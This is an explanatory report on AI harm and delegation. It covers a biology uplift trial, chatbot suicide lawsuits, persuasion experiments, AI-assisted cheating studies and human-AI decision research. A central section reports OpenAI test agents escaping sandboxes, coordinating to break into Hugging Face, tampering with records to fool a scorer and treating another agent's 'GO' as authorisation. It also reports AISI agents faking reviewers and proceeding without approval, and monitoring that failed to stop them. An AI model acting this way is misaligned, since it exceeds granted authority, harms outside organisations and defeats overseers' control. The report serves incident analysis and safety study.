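The participants' chat logs help explain why the models' knowledge was of limited use. The models often gave people incorrect sequences and materials for assembling DNA, and novices may not know enough to recognise a wrong answer. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Over the eight weeks, people with models lost some confidence in them, while people without models became more confident that one would have helped.

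Human review usually reduces harm, as when an official protects claimants by catching a benefit program's mistakes. Here it can increase harm, because an attacker who catches these errors in a model's output becomes more dangerous. Automation bias would make the attacker more likely to miss the errors and fail.

The trial does not show how much a 2026 model would help. Newer models, or models connected to specialised biology software, may make fewer mistakes with DNA sequences, and users are becoming more experienced. Manual skill may remain a barrier for longer, but a 2025 trial cannot establish that either. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. They tested only novices, so a trained biologist might gain more or less. The trial was easier than a real attempt in one respect, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to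 acquire anything.

### Anthropic's own assessment

In 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, judged that its models had reached its CB-1 capability threshold but not CB-2. CB-1 concerns significant help with known chemical or biological weapons for people with basic technical training, and CB-2 concerns help with novel weapons that could do far more damage. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic placed Mythos 5 below CB-2 but said that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

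These are a developer's judgements about its own products. A company might understate a danger that would delay a release, or assume the worst when its tests are inconclusive. A threshold judgement also does not measure what users achieve. Hong and colleagues point out that most public studies of people using models for biology have tested written planning and information retrieval, which may overstate how much a model helps in a laboratory. Their trial results and Anthropic's judgement could both be right, because the models improved in the year between them.

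Since the attacker would approve each step, the useful checks would have to come from others, such as a developer who blocks the request or a supplier who refuses to sell the materials. A better model would make the danger worse even if it still had no authority to decide anything. The structure of the problem therefore fits the capability account very well, but the trial offers only weak evidence that the models of 2025 gave novices much help.

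### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character.AI is an app where people talk to chatbots that play fictional characters or celebrities. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, spent months talking to several of them, especially one based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. He died by suicide in February 2024, and his mother, Megan Garcia, sued that October.

Garcia alleged that the company failed to prevent a relationship that drew her son away from his family, and that the app did not respond adequately when he wrote about harming himself. In the moments before his death, the chatbot encouraged him to "come home" to it, according to court documents described in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* (Duffy, 2026). Garcia later told Congress that the chatbot had engaged in sexual roleplay and falsely claimed to be a licensed psychotherapist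 (CBS News, *AI company, Google settle lawsuit over Florida teen's suicide*).

In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the claims proceed, including Garcia's claim that the app was a defective product. The judge declined at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment. She did not decide whether the chatbot had contributed to Setzer's death.

This court will probably never decide it, because in January 2026 Garcia agreed to settle with Character.AI, its founders and Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology and hired the founders. The parties did not disclose the terms. According to Gulf News' *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide*, the court filing described a settlement "in principle" that still needed the court's approval.

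Character.AI said in autumn 2025 that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its chatbots. It filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and is looking for a buyer. If it does not find one, it will shut down the platform, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026).

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide the following April, aged 16. His parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT validated his self-destructive thoughts and gave him detailed instructions. Freedom Bunker's *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit That Cites Chilling Chats* (2026) describes a separate lawsuit in which Oregon's attorney general repeats some of the allegations. According to the article, Raine said he wanted to leave a sign that might lead someone to stop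 him, and ChatGPT discouraged him from leaving one.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death and blames Raine's "misuse" of it. Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* reports that the company points to its terms of service, which prohibit asking for advice about self-harm. OpenAI claims that Raine told ChatGPT he had had suicidal thoughts since he was 11, and that people he trusted had ignored his pleas for help. It says his parents quoted the conversations selectively. The logs that OpenAI cites in its defence are sealed, so outsiders cannot check either side's account against them.

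Many other lawsuits against OpenAI have followed. One concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself after ChatGPT allegedly fed his delusions. In April 2026 a federal judge let his estate's suit continue alongside one by his mother's estate, which a California state court had grouped with a dozen similar cases. The ruling was procedural and did not decide whether ChatGPT was to blame (Legal Newsline, *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*). *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes coordinated suits that eight state attorneys general brought against the company in October 2026.

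OpenAI's liability remained unresolved in November 2026. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* describes families in a San Francisco court who do not yet know whether the law can hold the company responsible. No reported ruling has settled whether ChatGPT caused Raine's death.

Lawsuits are also a poor guide to how common such harm is. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, and some of them would die by suicide even if chatbots had no effect. Families sue over conversations that look damning, so lawsuits leave out the ones that persuaded someone to seek help. To find out whether chatbots raise or lower the number of suicides, researchers would need to compare similar people who used different chatbots or none.

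If the allegations are true, the chatbots were capable enough to hold a teenager's attention for months but not capable enough to respond to a crisis as a sensible adult would. Oregon's complaint cites tests in which ChatGPT's version for teenagers offered no source of help for a quarter of more than 200 prompts that called for a crisis response. A system that reliably recognised crises might have saved lives without any change in its authority.

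A human reviewer might also have helped by reading worrying conversations and contacting someone. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) describes a suit by the parents of a boy in Lebanon. They allege that he asked ChatGPT about ending his life 23 days before he died, and that OpenAI did not alert them or the authorities. Such alerts would reduce users' privacy, and false alarms could make teenagers less willing to confide in anyone. This review would also differ from human approval of a machine's decision, because the reviewer would be checking on the user.

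### Experiments on persuasion

The lawsuits allege that chatbots influenced what people thought and did. Experiments can test for such influence directly, at least on safer topics. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (first published June 2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues report four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations.

In three of the experiments, people rated how far they agreed with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned them either to a text conversation in which an AI model or a person tried to persuade them, or to a neutral chat with an AI on another topic. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a machine. A typical persuasive conversation lasted 14 minutes, and participants rated the proposal again afterwards. The table shows how many points each group of human persuaders moved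 opinion, compared with the neutral chat, and how much further the AI models moved it.

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. Many returned for another eight hours of practice with a tool that showed them what the AI would have said in their place, but this practice did not significantly improve their results.

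The AI's advantage seems to come from quantity. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the models to roughly human length and speed, their lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate claims did, and people mostly could not tell which claims were false.

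The fourth experiment measured action by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the neutral chat, a conversation with an AI model raised the average donation by 21 pence, and one with a professional canvasser by about 7 pence.

When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The researchers could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect on opinions, or any effect on a new donation.

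These results support the view that a system can affect decisions through ability alone, since the models had no authority over anyone's opinion or money. But the limit on length and speed complicates the capability account, because it removed the models' advantage without making them any less knowledgeable. An exposure limit similarly restrains a trading program without changing its strategy.

The experiments are only indirect evidence about companion chatbots. The researchers told the models to persuade adult strangers about policy or charity in short conversations. A teenager who talks to the same character for months may be much easier to influence, or may stop taking it seriously. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test whether repeated conversations sustain or strengthen the effect, which is probably the most important unknown for the cases in court.

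### Is relying on advice a form of delegation?

OpenAI's defence in the Raine case treats the user as in charge. Its terms tell people not to rely on ChatGPT as a "sole source of truth or factual information", much as Tesla tells drivers to supervise Autopilot. Both companies assign a duty that they know some people will not perform. According to Oregon's complaint, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that people rely on ChatGPT too much. He described young people who say they cannot make any decision without telling it everything going on in their lives.

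Supporters of the delegation account can reply that these people have in effect handed over their decisions and only carry them out. The argument is plausible, and it matches what Hawley said about Patriot crews and what Abraham's sources said about the officers who approved Lavender's targets.

But if all influence is delegation, a voter delegates to a campaign leaflet and a poisoner delegates to a chemistry textbook. Every harm that involves AI would then involve delegation, so finding it in a particular case would explain nothing. Even a catastrophe caused by a system that only answered questions would fit the account, so no evidence could count against it.

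A narrower definition avoids this. Advice amounts to delegation if someone asks a question intending to act on the answer, would have acted differently on a different answer, and does not check the answer against anything else. If Abraham's sources are right, those officers fit this definition.

A Florida pastor who is suing OpenAI may also have delegated a medical decision to ChatGPT. According to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, he alleges that the chatbot's inaccurate medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, caused him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs. He delegated the decision if he asked whether he needed a doctor and stayed at home because of the answer. The eye-test program IDx-DR makes a similar decision, but within limits set by a regulator.

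The most important fact about someone who wants to build a biological weapon is that they have already made the harmful decision themselves. Calling the case delegation would hide this. They may let a model choose their materials, as some participants in the laboratory trial did, but if the model refused, they would still have the same goal and could look for help elsewhere.

The people in the persuasion experiments do not fit either, because they did not ask anyone to decide for them. Mathias Habib's parents describe a similar influence. They say he asked ChatGPT whether Stoicism was a cult, and that over three months it steered him towards nihilism and reinforced troubling ideas about death. Someone influenced in this way still makes his own decisions, but he bases them on beliefs the machine helped to form. The reported claims in the Garcia and Raine cases mainly concern emotional dependence,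 encouragement and practical help, not questions the boys handed over to a chatbot.

This definition requires intent, which may be too strict for people who come to depend on a chatbot gradually. A lonely teenager might consult it about everything without intending to hand over a decision. Dropping the requirement would include him if he would have acted differently on different advice and had no other check on that advice. But it would also include anyone persuaded by a skilled speaker, even when no AI was involved. The stricter definition seems better, although it leaves some real dependence outside the delegation account.

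Even when reliance counts as delegation, the usual remedy of withdrawing authority is hard to apply. Michigan's agency could switch off automated fraud findings because it had given the program that authority. Nobody formally gives a chatbot authority over a user's life, so there is nothing to withdraw. Companies can instead change who may use the chatbot, how it responds to a crisis and what it claims to be. In May 2026 Pennsylvania sued Character.AI, alleging that one of its chatbots had claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist and given a fake licence number, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. A user who believes such a claim has a reason to follow the chatbot's advice without checking it.

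## AI agents that broke into outside systems in 2026

Unlike a chatbot, an AI agent acts through tools that people give it, so its authority should have a definite limit. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing exceeded their limits by reaching the internet from computers with no approved connection to it and then breaking into Hugging Face. Mitchell and colleagues at Hugging Face had argued against fully autonomous agents the year before.

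OpenAI described the intrusion in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and in a longer technical report. It also let three outside investigators examine the incident: two from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and one from the research group Redwood Research. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

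### A hacking test with impossible tasks

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can break into software. In each task, the agent must use a specified weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called the flag. According to the instructions, an agent would fail if it got the flag any other way.

According to Wijk and colleagues, about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI had trained it to persist at long tasks and to collaborate. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and many worked for days without anyone approving their actions.

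Formally, the agents had little authority. Each worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, without internet access or permission to contact the others, though it could reach an internal service that supplied software packages. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the filters that block dangerous hacking requests. The tests also had neither the standard instructions that tell customers' agents to stay within bounds nor the second model that reviews risky actions. OpenAI already had programs that read models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run them on these tests.

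Many of the tasks may have had no solution. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be broken into through the specified weakness, and no OpenAI model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the attack, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

### Warnings and discovery

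The behaviour began two months before the attack, during training.

| Date in 2026 | What agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left a note asking other agents for a missing file | – |
| 26 May | Reached the internet without permission | An OpenAI team noticed some of this activity around this time |
| 27 June | Probed OpenAI's internal network | On-call staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and its improvised message board, but let the run continue |
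| 4–7 July | Crashed the shared package service through heavy use | Security staff found that agents had taken control of the service, rebuilt it and let the tests resume |
| 8 July | Set up a new message board and reached the internet again | – |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July |
| 16–17 July | – | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, and OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
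| 19–20 July | Took control of a group of OpenAI's research computers | An alert led OpenAI to stop the tests and connect its agents to the attack |

The main message board began with an agent that had concluded its task was impossible and asked for ideas. Within hours, more than 50 agents were using it. About 1,200 took part over the next five days, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. (Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) speaks of thousands of agents on the board, but the investigators' count is much lower.)

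On 10 July, one agent found and shared login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed on the public internet. The agents combined these with previously unknown flaws in the company's software. They had administrator-level access to several groups of Hugging Face's computers less than 13 hours after first running their own commands on one of its servers.

The agents ran code on 41 servers, collected more credentials, downloaded four private code repositories and copied some private data, including some to places the public could see. One agent changed private source code, but the change never reached the live product. The agents also took over another customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing service, and used it as a base for the attack. OpenAI says its own customers' data was unaffected. With the access they had, the agents could probably have done far more damage, for example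 by deleting data.

OpenAI had people watching its systems, but they were too slow to help. Hugging Face, the victim, stopped the attack, and OpenAI realised a week later that its agents were responsible. The discovery began with an alert about OpenAI's own network. Investigators then found Hugging Face credentials in the agents' stored files and learned that two of them matched credentials Hugging Face had already replaced.

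### Why the agents attacked

OpenAI attributes the attack mainly to cheating, and says the agents were looking for solutions online. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But after reading the published ExploitGym paper, they believed the scorer would check how they had obtained each flag. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the agents could have passed by handing in the flags they already had.

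The agents' written reasoning shows that many recognised the attack as unauthorised and joined anyway, to help their "peers" and because they thought it would be useful for their own tasks. This casts doubt on Fortune's (2026) suggestion in July, before these findings, that the models might not have considered their work cheating. The findings fit better with the view of Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee quoted in the article, who thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Greenblatt (2026), in a summary of the investigation, adds that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. They tried to tamper with records of their own work, but chiefly to mislead the scorer.

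Some agents refused to take part, while others hesitated but were easily persuaded. One agent reasoned that it should not harm real systems and paused, but when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, it treated this as authorisation and continued. One coordinating agent gave out about 10% of all the assignments on the board while it was active. The agents had set up their own system of delegation, with a kind of approval step, but none of them had the authority to approve an attack.

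The investigators had good access to evidence, including about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' reasoning, but only six days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI chose the period they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. It did not pay them but gave them about $400,000 worth of free computing. There was far too much text for three people to read, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. They warn that Sol tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, so the account of the motive may be too charitable.

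### Ability, authority and inclination

The attack required finding new flaws in well-defended software and combining them, which weaker models could not have done. It also would have failed if the models' computers had truly had no route to the internet. The capability and delegation accounts are therefore each right about a necessary condition.

In the earlier cases, people decided how much authority a system had, such as MiDAS's power to seize tax refunds or the permission of Knight's router to trade, and the system stayed within it. OpenAI's agents used their capability to gain access that nobody had granted, which increased their authority. This is a problem for any scheme that scores capability and authority separately, such as ExxonMobil's, because a low permission rating offers no protection if the system can expand its own permissions.

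OpenAI gave the agents different limits on how much reasoning they could do, some far above what its products allow. Agents with higher limits were more likely to join the message board. More reasoning lets agents work unsupervised for longer but also makes them more capable, so the comparison does not show which of these made them more likely to join.

Nobody could have approved every command from tens of thousands of agents, but a person could have stopped the whole test, and on 27 June the staff on call had most of the information they needed to do so. OpenAI admits that the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board, which other employees had already seen. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to notice and act on several warnings. The attack would probably not have happened if someone with the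 power to stop the tests had put these reports together, so the institutional account explains this part best.

OpenAI says its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI reached that conclusion afterwards, when it knew what to look for. An alert would also have helped only if staff had acted on it, and in June staff received an alert but let the run continue.

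The three accounts contain little about inclination, meaning what a system tends to do with its ability and authority. CyberScoop (2026) reports that OpenAI considered the breach as much a failure of alignment (training a model to behave as intended) as of security. Training had rewarded, and so reinforced, some of the tricks the research model used to get around its restrictions. Agents had also learned to work together on shared tasks, which OpenAI believes led them to collaborate without permission.

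A model's inclination to attack outside systems can change without any change in its skill. OpenAI later repeated ExploitGym with the instructions and surrounding software that its customers' agents use. In some tests, the models' tendency to compromise computers outside the task fell by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary, but they suggest that the same models would have been much safer in ordinary customer use.

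With so many agents, even a hundredfold reduction in each one's chance of success may not be enough. If each of 30,000 agents has a 1-in-500 chance of finding a way out and sharing it, at least one is practically certain to succeed. If better instructions reduce each agent's chance to 1 in 50,000, the probability that at least one succeeds is still about 45%. The numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that the agents act independently until the first success, but it shows why the agents that refused made so little difference. One agent found the credentials and later the first way into Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds of others used its discoveries.

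### When the testers allow internet access

In July 2026, while the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing seven models on simulated networks in 122 runs, agents took unapproved actions against real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so none had to escape, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. The programmer Simon Willison called the result "entirely unsurprising" under those conditions. Most of the incidents involved Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, and a few involved GPT-5.6 Sol. In one incident, an agent proposed a harmful change to someone else's software, then used a second identity to pretend that another person had reviewed it.

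As at OpenAI, difficult tasks were part of the cause. Some tests were so badly configured that agents wrongly concluded that no legitimate solution existed. But according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (2026), AISI found that some agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions needed to solve the task properly. Removing tasks that seem impossible would therefore reduce the problem but not end it.

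### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol

In September, AISI published *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people rely on, so that the damage spreads to its users. The Next Web reports that Astra, tested before release and without OpenAI's hacking filters, completed such an attack in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody had asked for the attacks, and the targets were outside the task.

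If both models had the same tools, instructions and supervision, their authority was the same and only the model changed. The result then contradicts the simplest version of the delegation account, in which harm depends only on what people let a system do. It does not follow that greater ability caused the increase. A completed attack requires a model to attempt it and then succeed:

share of runs with a completed attack = share with an attempt × share of attempts that succeed

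Sol attacked successfully in 6.3% of runs and Astra in 29.2%, a gap that could reflect a difference in skill, in inclination to attack, or in both. If both models attempted an attack in 30% of runs, Sol would have succeeded in 21% of its attempts and Astra in about 97%, and the whole gap would be due to skill. If both succeeded in 90% of their attempts, Sol would have tried in 7% of runs and Astra in about 32%, and the whole gap would be due to inclination.

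Skill probably explains some of the difference, since OpenAI rates Astra's hacking ability as "Critical", above any of its earlier models. To measure inclination separately, researchers could leave both models an opportunity that takes no skill, such as a password in plain view, and count how often each uses it. They could measure ability by ordering both to carry out the attack.

By contrast, OpenAI's system card for Astra says the model stays within its authorised scope better than Sol, based partly on a simulation using more than 54,000 of the company's own programming tasks. OpenAI's safety overview also says Astra is less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. The conflicting results could both be right, because a model might overstep less often in everyday programming but more often in a difficult hacking test, or attempt fewer attacks but complete more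 of them.

OpenAI's system card also includes less favorable test results from outside evaluators. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* (2026), Astra created fake identities in simulations and sometimes asked for permission, then went ahead without human approval.

### When the attacker delegates

Unlike in the OpenAI and AISI incidents, the attackers in the campaign that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 deliberately used an agent against outsiders. Anthropic detected the campaign in September 2025 and described it that November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. A group that Anthropic believes works for the Chinese state directed Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and got into a small number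 of them.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the work. People stepped in at four to six important points in each campaign, for example to decide which data to take. They got it to cooperate partly by claiming to work for a security firm that was testing its clients' defences.

GTG-1002 therefore kept a human involved in the most important decisions, which made the attacks more effective. Claude sometimes falsely claimed to have found working credentials or presented public information as secret. The operators had to check its results, which slowed them down. As in the virus trial, the model's mistakes limited how much it helped.

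Delegation still helps explain the scale of the attack, because a small team could not have worked on 30 targets so quickly by hand. But the attackers had no reason to limit what they delegated, and Anthropic could only ban their accounts and warn the targets. The evidence also comes almost entirely from Anthropic, and security researchers complained that its report included few technical details they could check.

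### What OpenAI and Anthropic changed

OpenAI's first set of changes limits what agents can reach and how long they can act unobserved. It removed the package service from its research sandboxes and barred high-risk tests from any direct or indirect internet connection. Two separate layers of network controls now enforce this, so a single flaw should no longer let an agent out. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI also requires monitoring of their reasoning in all training and testing with tools. After the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under that rule, an alert like the one in June would be more likely to stop a run, if the monitoring rated it as severe.

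OpenAI also shut down the research model and locked away its weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. It paused reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful behaviour, for its latest models intended for release. New training rewards agents for stopping when a task is broken and teaches them to distrust instructions from other agents that have no authority over them. Axios reports that researchers expect better security alone to fail as agents become more capable, which is a good reason to change the models as well.

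OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold when the company published its account on 26 August. OpenAI restarted the run two days later, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026).

In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had also broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), the company said it had halted hacking tests run by outside parties, which limits where its models can act, and had paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

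On 20 September, soon after OpenAI introduced new limits, an agent in a training run got past network restrictions again and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI stopped that run and paused all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools, saying it would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters then relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for public release in October, because in internal tests it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

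## Experiments on who makes the decision

AISI's simulated hacking tests of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol compared different models that probably had the same authority. Other researchers have kept the task the same and varied whether a person, a machine or both together made the decision. The stakes in these experiments are much lower than in the cases above, but they can show whether changing who decides is enough to change the outcome.

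### Delegation and dishonesty

People can behave differently when they delegate a task. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested this with a game that behavioural scientists often use to measure cheating. Participants saw ten die rolls on a screen, reported each one and earned one US cent for every point they reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who always reported a six earned 60.

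The researchers randomly assigned 597 people either to report the rolls themselves or to instruct a simple program to do it in one of three ways.

| Who reported, and how | What a participant had to do to cheat | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Report a false number | About 95% |
| A program following rules | State which false number to report for a given roll | About 75% |
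| A program learning from examples | Choose a set of examples with inflated reports | About 50% |
| A program pursuing a goal | Turn a seven-position dial from "maximize accuracy" towards "maximize profit" | About 15% |

Köbis and colleagues attribute the results to people's dislike of seeing themselves as dishonest. A vague instruction lets people profit from a lie without telling it or even describing it. Honesty also fell among people who had to write explicit rules, which the researchers had not expected and this explanation does not cover.

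Because the researchers assigned people at random, the drop in honesty cannot come from dishonest people preferring to use machines. In a second experiment with 801 people, those in the program groups could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty rates were similar to those in the first experiment.

The figure for the dial may partly reflect careless choices. Only one of its seven positions counted as honest, so people turning it at random would have looked honest about 14% of the time. The main findings held when the researchers measured the size of the reported rolls instead, but careless choices would inflate that measure too.

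The programs in these two experiments could do little more than adjust a list of numbers, so their capability did not cause the extra cheating. This supports the delegation account more directly than any of the cases does. But the form of the instructions mattered even more than the decision to delegate. Honesty fell by about 20 percentage points when people wrote rules for a program instead of reporting themselves, and by another 60 when they set a goal instead of writing rules.

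A third experiment examined whether the agents receiving the instructions obeyed them. In it, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for a human agent and for a machine, and 975 others acted as the human agents. The writers did not ask machines to cheat significantly more often than they asked people, but the machines complied more often. Of the 55 requests for full cheating given to the models, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet carried out 98%, and Llama 3.3 carried out 79%. Human agents carried out only about 25–40% of such requests in this experiment and a similar one about tax, even though refusing cost them money.

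Some clerks refuse to falsify records, and an organisation that replaces its clerks with a model may therefore lose this unwritten check. Michigan's unemployment agency lost a similar check when it automated fraud findings that its staff had thought too harsh.

Adding warnings to the models' instructions helped, but the three newer models still mostly cheated after a general reminder that dishonesty is wrong. Only an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, placed at the end of the user's message, made honesty the most common response from all four models. A company using this method would have to foresee each kind of cheating and ban it explicitly.

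In the tax experiment, participants earned money, declared their income and paid 35% of the declared amount to the Red Cross. The models obeyed about 60% of requests to declare nothing. This time participants asked for slightly more dishonesty from machines than from human agents. On average, they intended machines to declare 82.9% of income and human agents to declare 85.0%.

All four models are old by late-2026 standards, and newer ones may refuse more often. People who will cheat for 25 cents when nobody can punish them might not falsify a safety record. Delegation also does not always make people behave worse. In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, groups had to contribute enough money to avoid a shared loss, and they cooperated more when artificial agents played for them, possibly because people who set an agent's strategy in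 advance cannot abandon it when tempted to contribute less.

### People and AI working together

Many organisations respond to the risks of delegation by letting a machine advise and a person decide. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured how well people, an AI system and the two together did the same task. They expressed each result as an effect size:

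g = (average score of the combination − average score of the better one alone) ÷ standard deviation

A negative g means that either the person or the machine would have done better alone than the two did together. The pooled result was a small loss of −0.23 (95% interval −0.39 to −0.07). Compared with people alone, the combination did considerably better (g = 0.64). Both results come from the same experiments, so a company can truthfully report that AI improved its staff's decisions even if the AI would have made better decisions without them.

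The loss was concentrated in decision tasks, where participants chose from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27). In creation tasks, such as writing text or making images, the combination performed better (g = 0.19), but there were few such results and the confidence interval included zero. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

Who was better alone mattered more. When people were better than the machine, working together beat both (g = 0.46). When the machine was better, adding a person made the result worse than the machine's own (g = −0.54). One set of experiments cited by Vaccaro and colleagues shows this with the same procedure and an equally accurate AI in both tasks:

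| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. In more than 95% of the systems they studied, a person made the final decision. As models improve, more tasks will resemble the hotel review task, and giving a person the final decision will be more likely to lower average accuracy.

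These experiments used systems from before mid-2023, so the size of the loss is best treated as a historical figure. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the overall loss disappears when the analysis includes only studies from 2022 and 2023. A newer synthesis, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), automatically adds studies as they appear, and almost none of its studies were in the earlier analysis. It again finds that AI improves people's performance, but that a person and AI together do not outperform the better of the two alone.

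*AutoAnalysis* also finds that combinations of people and AI do better when each handles different parts of a task, as in the Swedish screening trial, where the program decided how many radiologists read each image. Vaccaro and colleagues had found tentative evidence of this, but from only three such experiments. Their analysis found no significant difference when the AI explained its answers, whereas *AutoAnalysis* found that people gained more from AI that did.

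Average accuracy can be a bad guide when a few mistakes are far worse than the rest. Suppose a machine makes 10,000 decisions, including 500 ordinary errors that each cause a loss of 100 and one disaster that causes a loss of 1,000,000. A reviewer who adds 100 ordinary errors but has a 50% chance of stopping the disaster lowers accuracy from about 95% to 94%, yet cuts the expected loss from 1,050,000 to 560,000. An experiment with 500 of these cases would have only about a 5% chance of including the disaster, so it would probably show only that the reviewer lowers accuracy. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that people may be worth keeping for this reason in fields such as radiology if they catch the rare, serious errors, but the data in their study cannot show whether people do so.

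### Judges who overrule an algorithm

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied real decisions by 62 bail judges in a large city in the eastern United States. For each defendant, the judges saw risk scores and an algorithm's recommendation to release or detain the person before trial. By law, they could consider only the risk that the defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again. Judges overruled the algorithm in 18% of 37,855 cases, including more than half of its recommendations to detain.

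It is hard to tell which of these decisions were mistakes. If a judge releases someone, court records show whether that person was arrested again, but nobody can observe what a detained person would have done. Judges also differ in how many people they release, and the people released by a stricter judge might have a lower misconduct rate even if that judge is no better at predicting misconduct.

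Angelova and colleagues dealt with both problems by using the near-random way the court assigned judges to cases. Judges working similar shifts saw similar defendants, but some released just over 70% of them and others more than 95%. The researchers plotted each judge's misconduct rate against the share released and extended the trend to 100%, which estimates what would have happened if judges had released everyone. They repeated this for defendants below each risk score to estimate the algorithm's results at different release rates. Finally, they compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate:

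judge's effect = misconduct rate under the judge − misconduct rate if the algorithm had released the same share

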